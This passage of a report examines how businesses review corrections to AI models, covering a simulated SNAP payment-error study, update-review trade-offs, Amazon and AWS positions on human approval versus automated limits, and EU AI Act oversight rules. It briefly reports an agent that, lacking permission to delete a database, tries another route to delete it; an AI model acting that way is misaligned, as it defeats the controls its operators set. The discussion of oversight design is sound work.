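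The planted-error scores also don't account for false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right. Some probably were, because the original papers already had faults. But a policy owner who received 51 comments on each proposed rule would soon stop reading them.

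### AI flags combined with ordinary review

The SNAP study, published in November 2026, simulates one way to divide the work. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost. The simulation uses federal audit records to compare three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest. In the second, an AI reads the files and flags specific discrepancies. In the third, reviewers check all the flags first, then search the risky cases without flags.

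| Approach | States brought below 6%, of 27 |
|---|---|
| Risk ranking and ordinary review | 25 |
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Both | 26 |

(The 27 include the District of Columbia.)

Where both approaches reached the target, ordinary review alone typically took about seven times as much work as combined review. Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions, since no AI read any files. The simulation assumes that an AI flags 80% of the errors it can see and that 80% of its flags are right. It also assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, whereas searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Combined review still took less work in most states when the study varied these figures, but a real AI's performance could fall outside the tested range.

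Flags alone are less effective when the AI cannot detect some kinds of error. The simulated AI could detect a wage typed incorrectly from a payslip, but not a job that the applicant had never mentioned. With flags alone, California quickly reached the target, but Massachusetts never did. When the study narrowed the kinds of error the AI could detect, flags alone brought only 14 states below 6%. Flags combined with ordinary review still brought 25 states below 6%, because the review made up for most of what the AI missed.

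The combined design fell slightly short in the District of Columbia, which needed to eliminate about 57% of its errors by value but eliminated 55%. One reason is that reviewers checked only the flagged problem in a case, not the rest of the case. The same could happen in feedback review if an expert resolves the contradiction the software highlighted but misses a second fault in the correction and approves it.

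### Slow updates and bad updates

While a good correction waits for review, the assistant keeps repeating the mistake. In an invented example, staff submit 100 corrections, 90 of them right. Each right correction would prevent two wrong outputs a day, and each wrong one would add two. If review takes three days and rejects eight of the ten wrong corrections, delaying the right ones results in 540 wrong outputs (90 × 2 × 3).

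The value of this review depends on how long a bad update would otherwise last. If the business would take 60 days to notice and remove each one, rejecting eight prevents 960 wrong outputs. If it would take only 10 days, rejecting eight prevents 160, and the review does more harm than good. The benefit and harm are equal at about 34 days.

A business can focus on stopping bad updates or on finding and undoing them quickly. Quick removal works well for a knowledge base entry, which someone can delete in a minute, but badly for training examples, because the effects of a bad one are hard to spot and to separate from everything else the model learned. Checking first is therefore most worthwhile when a bad update would be hard to find or remove.

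Reviewing corrections also takes expert time. At 10 minutes each, 100 corrections take nearly 17 hours, often from the few people who know the policy best. They could start with the corrections that would affect the most cases. Until a correction is reviewed, the software can send the cases it would affect to a person, which limits the damage from the old mistake without committing the business to a new rule.

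### Amazon's argument against routine approval

Some security specialists doubt that routine actions should need human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve or reject an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). Brandwine compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

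Brandwine prefers layered automated limits. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions further for each task. The person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. According to The Next Web, none of these measures is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may try another way to delete it. Brandwine's team had better results when it told the agent why the action was prohibited.

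The company's own written position is more qualified. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a 2026 statement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls for controls outside the agent that its reasoning cannot override. But it leaves the final decision to a person before an agent moves money, changes valuable data or sends sensitive information outside the company. It warns that people will approve reflexively if they have to approve everything, and recommends requiring approval only for such high-consequence actions.

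AWS also describes how a business can give an agent more autonomy. The business records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent's record on a type of task is good over a long period, the business moves that type of task from approval in advance to review afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy. It can reverse the change if results get worse.

The third item in that record, evidence of what was right, matters most. If reviewers approve by reflex, their decisions will almost always match the agent's recommendations, and the agent will seem reliable enough to work without review. A blind audit sample would provide the missing evidence.

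Amazon's experience also supports keeping people involved in some decisions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an incident in which it lost orders. The incident involved advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, the kind of source a check in step two should catch. AWS guidance on coding agents recommends human approval before code goes live, because agents can spread a flawed pattern across many projects before anyone notices it.

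Automated limits can stop the assistant from writing to its own rule store, cap refunds, or block any update that fails a fixed test, but a person has to judge whether a permitted refusal was correct. Updates are much rarer than outputs, so a business that stops approving each output could still have someone approve each new rule.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will make some of these safeguards legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system.

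Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. This clearly covers an assistant that updates itself from live cases. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that only adds to its memory, or one that its provider retrains and tests every few months.

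Both articles cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The second is AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Software that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, but an assistant that screens a shop's refund claims or drafts its letters usually would not.

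The duties in Articles 14 and 15 fall mainly on providers, the organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Article 26 separately requires a business that only uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before that date through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July. The official timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

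| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14, 15 and 26.

Businesses still have little official detail on how to comply. The EU planned technical standards, and companies that followed them would be presumed to comply, but the drafters missed two deadlines. European Parliament Research lists only one standard, on quality management, as published by October 2026. McClune complains that nobody has said exactly how to provide the required oversight or who should do it.

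Article 111(2) gives systems on the market before the relevant date a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. A business that keeps updating its assistant from corrections will therefore have to judge whether an update changes the design enough to end the grace period.
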